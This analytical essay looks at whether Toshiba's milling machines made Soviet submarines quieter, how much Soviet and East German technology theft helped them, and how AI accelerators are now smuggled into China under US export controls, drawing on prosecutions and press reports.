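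Machinery is usually a nuclear submarine's biggest source of noise. Turbines, gears, generators and reactor pumps all vibrate, and the vibration passes through their mountings and the hull into the sea. Because these machines run at steady speeds, they produce steady tones that a computer can pick out from the background. Designers can put the machinery on a "raft", a platform on flexible mounts that keeps much of the vibration away from the hull. They can also demand better-made parts. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003), a history of the US Navy's anti-submarine work, describes an American submarine, the *Gurnard*, that was surprisingly noisy when it left the shipyard. Its design was sound, but its suppliers had delivered equipment with many small flaws.

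The propeller makes noise in two main ways. One is cavitation. As a blade turns, the pressure on one side of it drops, and if it drops far enough, the water there boils into bubbles that collapse with a crackle. Cavitation gets worse as the submarine speeds up and eases as it dives, because deeper water is under more pressure.

The other kind of propeller noise occurs even at low speed. The hull and fins leave a disturbed wake, and each blade gets a push as it passes through. A seven-bladed propeller turning once a second therefore gives off seven pulses a second, a frequency engineers call the blade rate. The sound is too low for people to hear, but it travels a long way. The same pushes can make the blades and the propeller shaft vibrate.

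Water flowing past the hull also adds some noise. Wicken concluded that machinery was the main source, because Norway's chief of defence had said in 1985 that modern diesel submarines were too quiet to find by listening alone, even though they have hulls and propellers too. The comparison is imperfect because a diesel submarine running on batteries usually moves slowly, which also makes its propeller quieter.

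### What a better-cut propeller can change

Cavitation tends to start at a bump or a badly shaped edge, so a smooth, accurately cut blade lets a submarine go faster before bubbles form. Accuracy also affects the noise at the blade rate, but the shape of the blade matters more. On a "skewback" propeller the blades curve backwards, so each one enters the disturbed water gradually. These blades are awkward to cut and have to match each other, so a machine with five or more axes is useful.

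A better propeller does not make a submarine's gears or pumps quieter. A post on the message board of IUSSCAA, an association for veterans of the American listening system, describes gear noise in the Akula class, the quiet attack submarines of the mid-1980s, and attributes it to the crude machines that cut the gears. A message board is weak evidence, but the example shows how a submarine with a perfect propeller could still make noise that better tools might have prevented.

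A milling machine also can't design a propeller, and an American specialist told the Washington Post that the real Soviet breakthrough was in design and engineering. Norwegian and American researchers who studied the damage seem to have agreed. According to Wicken, American propellers in the late 1980s were still largely handmade. Workers cast the propeller, used a computer-controlled machine to remove the extra metal, then measured the blades and finished them by hand. Experts in Norway and the United States thought Soviet craftsmen could make good quiet propellers without any computer control, but only slowly and in small numbers.

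So the machines would mainly have helped the Soviet Union make more good propellers, and make them sooner. That could still matter a great deal to a navy with about 300 submarines.

### The order of events

Some of the dates below come from two 1987 press reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* covers the findings of the company's American lawyers. A *Defense News* article, preserved in a Pentagon press digest in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Jewry (4)* folder, covers the dispute about the machines' effect.

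| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1968 to 1985 | John Walker's spy ring sells US Navy secrets to Moscow | Wicken |
| 1970s, if at all | A French firm delivers propeller-milling machines | Los Angeles Times |
| 1978 | The first Victor III attack submarine goes to sea | Cote |
| Autumn 1979 | Soviet buyers start looking for milling machines in Japan | Wicken |
| 1981 | The US Navy realises how quiet the Victor III is | Cote |
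| December 1983 | Two of Toshiba Machine's four nine-axis machines are in place | King's College London |
| 1984 | The Sierra and Mike attack submarines enter service | Ronald Reagan Presidential Library |
| Late 1984 | All four of its five-axis machines are running | King's College London |
| 1985 | The first Akula enters service | Ronald Reagan Presidential Library |

The Victor III is the clearest case of a Soviet submarine that was quieter without the milling machines. It went to sea a year before the Soviets approached the Japanese and about five years before the first Toshiba machine was ready. American officers had been expecting quieter Soviet submarines for two decades. They had predicted that the missile submarines of 1976 would be the first, and were embarrassed when these were as loud as ever. They made the opposite mistake with the Victor III. Admiral James Watkins, the head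 of the US Navy, told senators in March 1984 that the Navy had misjudged these submarines and "found that they were quieter than we thought".

Watkins also said that towed microphones tuned to very low frequencies had worked against the Victor III every time, and he mentioned propeller blade rates as something to listen for. Cote infers from this that Soviet engineers had quietened the machinery, probably with rafts, but had not yet fixed the propeller. If so, a propeller-milling machine could not have produced the Victor III's main improvement.

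By contrast, Cote writes, the Akula's low-frequency tones had fallen below the level of its general noise, which was close to that of older American submarines. The Navy could no longer rely on SOSUS to find it. One participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to track a single submarine. Cote credits the Toshiba machines with making the necessary skewback propellers possible, but he bases this on a paper by the naval analyst Norman Friedman.

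### Could the first Akula have had a Toshiba propeller?

The milling machines could have made Soviet submarines quieter, but there was little time for that. Kazuo Kumagai, the trading company employee who had exposed the sale, worked through the delivery dates and thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that the Soviets had made any high-performance submarine propellers on the machines before 1985. In his view, the timing ruled out the machines' use for the Sierra and the Mike, but not for the Akula or the last few of the 20 or so Victor IIIs.

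His argument is weaker if the nine-axis machines cut submarine propellers, because two of them were in place by the end of 1983 and cutting a propeller took only about 20 days. A shipyard could also have fitted a new propeller to a submarine it had already launched. But American officials came to think the five-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, and those were not all running until late 1984, a few months at most before the first Akula entered service.

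In February 1985 Vice Admiral Lee Baggett told senators that the newest Soviet attack submarines were about as quiet as most American ones. According to Cote, Baggett was referring to both the Akula and the Sierra. If Kumagai was right about the dates, the Soviets had built at least one very quiet submarine, the Sierra, without a Toshiba propeller. But Baggett may have been partly predicting, since the Navy had had little time to listen to either class.

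Kumagai also calculated that the machines could cut 48 propellers a year, so by the end of 1987 nearly half the Soviet submarine fleet should have had new ones. Yet American data suggested that only about ten submarines of the four newest classes had become quieter since their launch. Either the Soviets were using the machines for other ships much of the time, or new propellers made less difference than people in Washington believed. Kumagai had helped with the sale and had reason to play down its effects, but he still thought it was dangerous, mainly because the Soviets could now make propellers much faster. Norway's government and the director of its defence research institute thought so too.

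### The French machines

Toshiba's lawyers offered a different defence, based on the French Forest Line machines that Toshiba Machine's employees had seen in 1983. The lawyers suggested that if the Soviets already had this technology, Toshiba Machine had not given them anything new.

Forest Line became part of a larger group in 1982. The group's managing director said he knew of no such sale, but that any irregular sale must have involved equipment delivered in the 1970s. French machines from that decade could have cut propellers for the Victor III. But American listeners could still hear that submarine's blade rate, so either the machines were not good enough or the Soviets did not yet have the right design.

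An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the French equipment had been there all along, but the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". This is wrong as a general statement, because Watkins described the quiet Victor III to the Senate when the first Toshiba machines had been in place for only about three months. It is more defensible if the official meant the Akula. Even then, it shows only that the submarines became quieter after the machines were installed, and the Soviets were changing several other things about their submarines at the same time.

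### What Walker told them

John Walker was a US Navy warrant officer whose ring spied for Moscow for 17 years. He told the Soviets how the Americans tracked submarines, including the location of underwater listening equipment. Wrubel writes that the Soviets learned from him that their propellers were too loud and then sought machine tools. This account is plausible and fits the order of events, but it is an inference from what each side did.

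According to Cote, Moscow also learned from Walker how vulnerable its missile submarines were, which is why the Soviet navy began in the 1970s to concentrate on protecting them. His information could have helped Soviet captains avoid the microphones too, which would have made their submarines harder to find even if they were no quieter. Some of the contacts the Americans lost in the 1980s may therefore be weak evidence that the submarines had become quieter.

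The Walker ring was active long enough before 1978 to have influenced the Victor III. *The War Beneath the Seas*, a *Newsweek* article (Beck, Willenson and Horrock, 1985), quoted the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman as suggesting that the ring may have prompted the Soviets to build quieter submarines. Other experts told the magazine that the Soviets would have had to do this anyway, because American listening equipment was so good.

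The article is also useful because it appeared in June 1985, before American officials are known to have heard of the milling machines. Naval intelligence experts told *Newsweek* that the Soviets had made a "quantum leap" in silencing. They credited precisely made engines, sound-absorbing hull coatings and changes to the outside of the hull. The article did not list better propellers as a reason.

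### The argument in Washington

In 1987 US officials gave different explanations for the quieter Soviet submarines. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed the milling machines. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that Walker's spy ring was "in no small measure" responsible. Melvyn Paisley, one of Lehman's assistant secretaries, said that most of the advances in Soviet submarines were not stolen or bought from the United States. He made exceptions for acoustics and production technology, and milling machines are production technology.

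Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's technology security office, said the sale had done "explicit harm" to America's ability to detect submarines. Another Pentagon official thought it had saved the Soviets seven to ten years in propeller development. The Pentagon gave Congress its evidence in secret, and *Defense News* found no public evidence that the machines had made the new submarine classes quieter. Wicken thinks that Bryen's colleagues publicised the case partly to defeat an effort in Congress to loosen export controls, though that motive does not make their claims wrong.

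The most striking public claim was that the milling machines alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. Supporters of this claim said an American submarine had followed a noisy Soviet submarine to port, and that the Soviet submarine was much quieter when it came out again. A new propeller could explain this, but so could repairs to the submarine's machinery.

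Senator Jesse Helms gave another version, saying that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and now had to be within 10. That is also a factor of 20, but in range rather than noise. If sound spreads equally in all directions, it weakens with the square of the distance, and the noise would have to fall 400-fold to shorten the range this much. If the surface and the seabed confine the sound, so that it spreads only sideways, a 20-fold fall would be enough.

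Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements had halved the noise of Soviet submarines every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without a sudden breakthrough. The American experience suggests that progress was less even, with little improvement until 1976 and a big step soon afterwards. But that step was the Victor III, which came before the Toshiba machines could have contributed. One of the Norwegian researchers, Jarl Johnsen, said publicly that the Americans were exaggerating the consequences of the sale. His government was trying to avoid sanctions, although the head of the committee he had advised then toned down his remarks.

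### What the damage estimates counted

King's College London reports allegations that the sale did between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy, but does not explain either figure. The estimates in between are easier to examine, and they measured different things:

- More than $10 billion was the possible cost of modifying American detection equipment to pick up quieter submarines.
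- $25 billion to $30 billion was a Pentagon official's estimate of what the United States would have to spend on anti-submarine warfare over 15 to 20 years to make up for the Soviet gains.
- $30 billion was Representative Duncan Hunter's estimate of the cost of building American submarines that could deal with the new threat.

The Pentagon was working on an official estimate but kept the amount secret. Some members of Congress wanted Japan and Norway to pay compensation, so they had a reason to prefer a high estimate.

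All three figures describe the cost of responding to quieter Soviet submarines, whatever made them quieter. The United States was already paying much of that cost. According to Wicken, the Navy spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987. An admiral described the Navy's next attack submarine, the Seawolf, to Congress in March 1985, nine months before Kumagai wrote to CoCom.

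A fairer estimate would count only the cost of responding sooner. Suppose the United States would have had to spend $30 billion eventually, and the sale brought this forward by the seven to ten years the Pentagon official suggested. At 5 percent interest, spending the money early would cost roughly $9 billion to $12 billion. Even that is probably too high, because it assumes the propellers accounted for all the quieting. But a small fraction of it would still be far more than the roughly $17 million the Soviets paid for the nine-axis machines.

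### What the timing supports

The milling machines cannot have been the only reason Soviet submarines became quieter, because the Victor III was quiet before they arrived. They may also have come too late for the first Akula. They were in place for the later Akulas and for replacement propellers on older submarines, and both would have benefited from a faster supply of accurate blades. The machines probably did help make Soviet submarines quieter in the second half of the 1980s, mainly by speeding up production. How much they helped is unknown, because neither navy has published measurements of the same submarine before and after it received a new propeller.

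## How far did leakage undermine the embargo?

Leakage helped thousands of Soviet weapons projects and saved some of them years of work, but the Soviet Union never caught up in computers. People who disagree about whether the embargo worked are often measuring different things. Some count what Soviet collectors obtained, while others look at the share of requests the collectors met. One could also measure how much time and money Soviet engineers saved, or how far behind the West they remained. The collectors look much more successful when judged by the quantity they obtained than by the remaining gap.

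### What the engineers used

Soviet military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents that collectors sent home between 1976 and 1980, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That came to about 15,000 machines and samples and 80,000 documents, far fewer than the totals that American and Soviet officials often quoted.

The amount of equipment an industry received was also a poor guide to how much it benefited. The Soviet chemical industry received almost 4,000 pieces, more than any other industry except electronics, but ranked only tenth of 12 in research costs saved. Aviation ranked sixth for equipment and second for savings. Aircraft designers probably gained more from a few sets of good documents than chemists did from a large delivery of instruments.

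### One-third or three-quarters?

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about a third of requirements were met each year, wholly or in part, while Weiss gave a figure of two-thirds to three-quarters for Line X. These estimates need to be reconciled.

The Pentagon also counted complete successes, which allows a rough check. Collectors fully met just over 3,500 requirements from 1976 to 1980, or about 700 a year. That is about 20 percent of the more than 3,500 requirements the VPK was issuing each year by the early 1980s. But the list was growing by about 15 percent a year, so it must have been shorter in the late 1970s. If it reached 3,500 in 1981, it had averaged about 2,350 over the previous five years, and collectors had fully met about 30 percent of it. Both percentages fit the Pentagon's figure of one-third once partial successes are added, and both are far below Weiss's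 figure.

Renewed requests might explain why Weiss's figure is higher than the Pentagon's. Partial successes do not explain the gap, because the Pentagon had already included them. The Pentagon described the unmet two-thirds of requests as "still targeted", so collectors who failed one year could try again the next. With a one-in-three chance each year, they would have met 56 percent of any batch of requests after two years, 70 percent after three and 80 percent after four. With a 20 percent chance each year, they would have met two-thirds after five years. Weiss gave no period for his figure, but he was describing what Line X had obtained since 1970, which was long enough to reach two-thirds at either rate.

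This calculation slightly overstates the collectors' success. It assumes that every request had the same chance of being met each year, but in practice they would have met the easy ones first and been left with the hard ones.

Line X may also have done better than the other collectors, though renewal is the simpler explanation. All collectors together met roughly 1,170 requirements in a year, wholly or partly. If Line X met 300 of these, and that was 70 percent of its own list, it had about 430 requirements, and the other collectors met 28 percent of the remaining 3,070. The GRU had more successes for several ministries, but it may also have had many more requests to meet. This is a guess, because the Pentagon did not publish the number of requirements assigned to each service.

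The Pentagon thought the low annual success rate strongly suggested that Western security and export controls were having an effect. They probably were, but collectors could also fail because a request was vague or underfunded. The rate also depends on how much the ministries asked for, and they asked for more every year, partly because earlier successes had raised their expectations. Complete successes were increasing too, and the Pentagon expected more than 5,000 of them between 1981 and 1985. Comparing success rates for controlled and uncontrolled items would be more useful, but the Pentagon did not give those rates.

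The annual rate is better evidence of delay. A request with a one-in-three chance of being met each year takes three years on average, which is a long time in chipmaking.

### Savings in rubles and years

Soviet ministries reported that Western technology had saved them about 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. At the exchange rate the Pentagon used for research, that was about $2.2 billion.

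Soviet managers tended to inflate these savings, but the accounting also left some out. It covered running costs, such as salaries, bonuses and sometimes work at test ranges, but not buildings and equipment, and it counted a saving only in the year the technology arrived. For example, Western methods for making fibreglass saved 20 million rubles a year on air tanks for submarines, but the ministries counted only one year's saving. Nobody has shown whether the exaggerations or the omissions were larger.

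Even if the total is right, the average saving per project was modest. Well over 4,000 military research projects benefited each year in the late 1970s, so each saved at most 70,000 rubles a year on average. The Pentagon equated half a billion rubles with more than 100,000 man-years of research, and at that rate 70,000 rubles would have paid for about 14 researchers for a year.

The savings may not have covered the cost of buying the technology. The VPK's fund was worth about $7 billion over the same five years. Collectors did not spend all of it, but if they spent a third, the technology cost slightly more than the $2.2 billion it saved. This comparison is shaky because it relies on two exchange rates and an assumed level of spending. Soviet officials also wanted better weapons, and would have paid something for them even if they saved nothing on research.

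The savings also look small beside Soviet research spending. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces the summary of a secret 1983 American intelligence estimate, which put Soviet spending on military research and development at about twice the American level and about half of all Soviet research spending. The summary gave no total in rubles, but the Pentagon's own research and development budget was roughly $13 billion in 1980. If the Soviet Union was spending double that, the $640 million it reportedly saved in 1980 was about 2.5 percent of its military research and development spending. The Pentagon said this saving came from only part of the technology acquired, but even three times that amount would have been less than 8 percent.

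Western documents mattered a great deal in a few cases that averages hide. The best example is the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet engineers wanted a "lookdown/shootdown" radar, which lets a pilot find and attack an aircraft flying below. This is difficult because the ground also reflects the radar beam, and its much stronger echo can mask the target. A moving aircraft slightly changes the frequency of its echo, so a computer that separates the frequencies quickly enough can pick it out.

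The F-18 documents described mathematical methods for doing this, along with ways to design the components, map terrain and sharpen the radar picture. Soviet engineers based the radars of their newest fighters on them. The aviation and radar industries estimated that the documents saved them five years of development and about 35 million rubles. That sum was about 2.5 percent of the savings that all 12 industries reported over five years.

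The same papers helped the Soviets prepare to fight the F-18. Together with documents on another American fighter, the F-14, the papers helped Soviet engineers specify equipment to counter both aircraft's radars. They also prompted two long-term projects to design a new radar-guided missile. A table of research costs saved would reflect little of this military benefit.

The five years saved in developing the new radar did not necessarily bring it into service five years sooner. The Pentagon said that Western documents could cut up to five years from a project in its early stages and up to two from an advanced one, but that the basic time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same. The National Intelligence Council said that Western technology produced more capable weapons sooner. Both could be right if Soviet designers used the time they saved to attempt more ambitious designs. The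 weapon would then arrive on the usual schedule, but years before Soviet engineers could have designed it on their own.

### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The US Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's former adviser, gave a figure of 15 years, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

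| Source of the estimate | Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 1983 | Microelectronics | 3 to 5 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |
| National Intelligence Council, 1983 | Computing, depending on the area | 5 to 15 years |
| National Intelligence Council, 1983 | Military technology as a whole | About 5 years |
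| Sagdeev, 1994, cited by Weiss | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years |

Time alone cannot explain the difference between a five-year lag and a 15-year lag. A country that makes no progress falls one more year behind each year. If Soviet chips were five years behind in 1985, they could have been at most 11 years behind when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

So either one side was wrong or they were describing different things. Sagdeev included computers, and the American estimate also had some of Soviet computing that far behind. It put the lag at 10 years in software and 15 in peripherals such as disk drives and printers. The American figures described technology ready for use in designing a new weapon. The military had first claim on money and foreign equipment, so a Soviet scientist looking for a decent computer probably saw a much larger gap than an analyst studying the best military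 chips.

Each figure may also have suited the person giving it. Pentagon officials wanted stricter controls, and a rapidly closing gap made stopping theft look urgent. Sagdeev was writing after the Soviet collapse, when few people wanted to defend Soviet industry. His estimate seems more believable for computing as a whole, while the American estimates seem more believable for military chips.

The two American estimates of the gap in chips also differ by a year, which is well within the uncertainty of either. The gap may have started to widen again between 1983 and 1985, as the Pentagon expected it to once Western circuits became too complex to copy easily.

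Soviet laboratories were years behind American ones in computing, but the gap could be smaller in deployed weapons. Soviet forces received new or modernised weapons in each category every five to 10 years. According to the National Intelligence Council, this let them move computer technology into service an average of six years faster than the United States did. The computer in a Soviet missile might therefore be close in age to the computer in an American missile.

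Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the Toshiba machines arrived, so a narrower gap does not prove that Western technology narrowed it. The link is clearer in microelectronics, where Soviet factories had installed large amounts of Western equipment. The intelligence estimate called Western technology "a major factor" in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers, although Soviet research spending was also rising.

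### What the Stasi's records show

East Germany offers better evidence on what theft did for a whole economy. The Stasi, its security ministry, ran a large network of industrial spies in the West, and a database of what they sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to test whether industries that received more information became more productive.

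The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had tagged each piece with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". The two economists sorted the 2,000 most common keywords by industry, which let them assign about 152,000 pieces to one or more of 16 industries. About 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

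They then estimated total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, for each industry in East and West Germany. They compared the information an East German industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They controlled for lasting differences between industries, anything that affected all industries in the same year, the initial size of the gap, and patent applications, which they used as a measure of each country's own research.

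The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information. On average, industries received about 1.5 items per million euros of output over three years. An increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items) was associated with a fall of about 7 percent in West Germany's productivity relative to East Germany's. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports a slightly larger effect from the final version of the study.

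The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that it expected to fall behind, or it might have found more to steal where West Germany was advancing fastest. Either would make espionage look less useful than it was. The economists therefore made a second estimate based on informants who were already working in 1970, before any later change in priorities. A third was based on the loss of productive informants. Both were larger than the main estimate, though the differences were not statistically significant.

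They also compared West Germany with 18 other, mostly Western countries that did not receive the Stasi's information. These countries did not appear to gain from East German spying, whereas they should have if the result merely reflected ups and downs in West German industry.

West German industry was almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989, a gap of 189 percent. In an earlier version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. But their calculation makes the ratio between the two countries 6.3 percent larger, which would widen the gap to about 207 percent. The final version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), roughly doubles the effect, concluding that without espionage East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's.

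Although large for a spy service, these benefits are small for an economy so far behind. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* converts the 2017 estimate into about 0.3 percent in extra income a year.

The computer and electronics industry received most of the information and still fell further behind. Its gap grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, but the economists estimated that it would have reached 562 percent without espionage. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up", but not to become a world leader.

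The electronics figure is less certain than the average for all industries. Electronics was much further behind the West German level than average, and in the industries furthest behind, the effect of the information was too small to distinguish from chance. The information helped most in industries already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could put it to use.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. Stasi staff graded about 40 percent of the information and rated only 2.8 percent of that "very valuable", but these items had by far the largest effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help somewhat more than average ones, which suggests that the grades or the estimates were imperfect. Still, the pattern resembles the Soviet one, in which officials rated only 5 to 10 percent of fulfilled requirements as most significant.

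The Soviet Union may have gained less from each item than East Germany did. East German spies worked in a neighboring country that shared their language, and the Soviet economy was known for struggling to turn research into products. The study also measured industrial productivity, which is a poor measure of the quality of a fighter's radar.

### Did copying hold the copiers back?

Copying hurt research at home. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries filed fewer patents after receiving more stolen information. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the average East German rate. The estimate is imprecise, and patents are a rough measure of research, but the direction makes sense because a manager who could get a working design from the Stasi had less reason to pay engineers to invent one.

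Even so, the stolen information was valuable to East Germany. The economists assumed in their simulation that without espionage the country would have done more research of its own. That extra research would have made up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work the economists cite, was more critical of the Stasi's technical espionage. She argued that it ultimately failed because the secrecy spies need conflicts with scientists' need to exchange ideas. According to OODA Loop, she thought it had worked well for polyurethane and for the IBM 360 computer of the 1960s, but stalled when East Germany turned to advanced chips.

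One of those chips held a megabit of memory. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for samples and documents. Informants delivered chip designs, manufacturing information and a sample between May and September 1988, and the Stasi recorded that several items "partly" met the request. The company waited about 18 months for the first of these deliveries, and then still had to learn to manufacture the chip.

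The National Intelligence Council similarly argued in 1983 that the Soviet Union's heavy use of Western ideas reinforced its inferiority and dependence. Copies lag behind originals because engineers need a sample before they can start. If it takes three years to get a sample and two more to reproduce it, the design will be five years old when the copy appears, however skilled the engineers are. The West could also cut off the supply, or design weapons to defeat copies of equipment it knew well. Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American politics blog, adds that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

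The best reply comes from the same intelligence estimate, which said that competing with the West and acquiring its technology had been essential to many Soviet military gains. Copying a proven design was less risky than inventing one, and it freed researchers for other work. Although the Soviets copied chips, they had successfully developed their own designs in a few fields, such as some nuclear weapons and storable liquid fuel for missiles.

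Soviet forces also did not need the world's best technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought they already had adequate technology in nearly every important military field and depended on the West mainly for innovation. Their tanks were already as good as the West's or better, and they used Western technology to improve them further. Soviet generals could reasonably prefer a good copied radar now to a better domestic one that might never arrive.

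The argument that copying alone held back Soviet industry is weaker, because the problems that made copying attractive would have slowed Soviet research anyway. The East German patents suggest that copying worsened these problems, but not that it caused them.

### What if there had been no embargo?

The embargo leaked, but the Soviet Union would surely have obtained more technology if the West had sold it freely. Its scarce foreign currency would have bought more without smugglers' mark-ups. At five times the normal price, money that would have bought 100 chip testers bought only 20. Legal buyers could also get training, spare parts and repairs without secretly sending broken machines back to California.

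The embargo was most effective against supercomputers. According to Sagdeev, Soviet leaders saw having one as a mark of a superpower and thought it inexcusable not to. But Weiss says that Line X never obtained the designs for one and that Soviet scientists could not build one themselves. He credits the 1974 export policy with stopping Western help. Supercomputers were probably easier to control than most goods, since few companies made them and a buyer would have needed years of support.

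Unrestricted Western sales would not have fixed the way Soviet factories worked. Soviet ministries might also have bought so much Western equipment that they neglected their own research even more, which would have left them badly exposed if the West later stopped selling. Détente was too short and too limited to show whether this would have happened.

The East German study partly tests whether espionage made up for missing trade. If it did, stolen information should have helped most in industries whose imports fell furthest short of West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson found that it helped about equally regardless of the size of the shortfall. They suggested that stolen know-how may also have helped factories use the machines they could import. More trade would therefore probably not have made espionage unnecessary.

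West German industries imported about eight times as much as East German ones, relative to their output. The embargo explains less of this gap than the economists claimed, because East Germany was also short of foreign currency and its central planners would have limited imports even without the embargo.

Export controls were also the wrong defence against some of the most damaging losses. The F-18 documents saved the Soviets five years of work on radar without their having to buy one, and a stricter embargo on goods would not have protected those documents. The controls mattered much more for chip factories, which needed thousands of machines that worked together and people who knew how to run them. The Soviets obtained much of that equipment, but they paid heavily for it and were still behind.

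## How are AI accelerators smuggled today, and how much gets through?

Smugglers get AI accelerators into China with front companies, false customs papers and firms in third countries, much as Werner Bruchhausen got chip testers to Moscow, but a single case can now involve hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or around a third of the AI computing power in China. The true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026 and probably gives them more computing power than smuggling does.

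### What the rules allow

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Since November 2023, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries have needed licences too. Some firms seem to have doubted this after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce a worldwide rule on AI chips. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Quartz (2026) quoted a BIS spokesperson saying the requirement had been in place since 2023, so any unlicensed purchases after it took effect would have been illegal.

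As of December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send any of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips to China. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, but in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the older H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) lists some of the conditions: American buyers must have enough supply, an independent tester in the United States must check the chips, and the exporter must guard against unsuitable customers and remote users. Few chips have gone through this channel. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

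A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

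The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, though exporters must report the sales.

### From the order to the airport

Recent American prosecutions describe much the same steps as the Soviet diversions of the 1970s and 1980s.

Chinese buyers appear to pay for smuggled chips in advance. Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Soviet buyers usually paid against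 proof of shipment, so Chinese buyers may be taking more of the risk themselves.

Someone then has to buy the chips without alarming the seller. In a Florida case, prosecutors say two of the four defendants bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company they owned that never sold any property. A third defendant's electronics firm in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. As in Bruchhausen's day, a domestic sale needed no export licence. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

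The Super Micro case is much bigger, and the buyer was abroad. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, starting around October 2023. The three include one of the company's co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company posed as the customer. They have not charged Super Micro itself. If the charges are true, the case resembles Toshiba Machine's more than Bruchhausen's, since people close to the manufacturer were deceiving the government.

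Grunewald cites reports that the buyer was OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Running that many servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred. A supplier could have noticed this without inspecting the shipments.

Smugglers then disguise the goods. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman charged alongside the Houston case but over a separate scheme, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the chips were listed on shipping papers as generic computer parts. Another defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China, and discussed a false story to get detained chips released.

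Inspectors may also visit the supposed customer, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for this. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that prosecutors say shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they put on dummy servers. An inspector who checked the serial numbers against a list would have found that they matched.

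Finally, the goods pass through a third country, often Malaysia in reported cases. In October 2026 American authorities arrested a Californian, Greg Lui, who is accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, 2026). Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026) and had made another seizure, worth $12.2 million, by late October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The paperwork listed the first shipment as computer components and the second as electric components.

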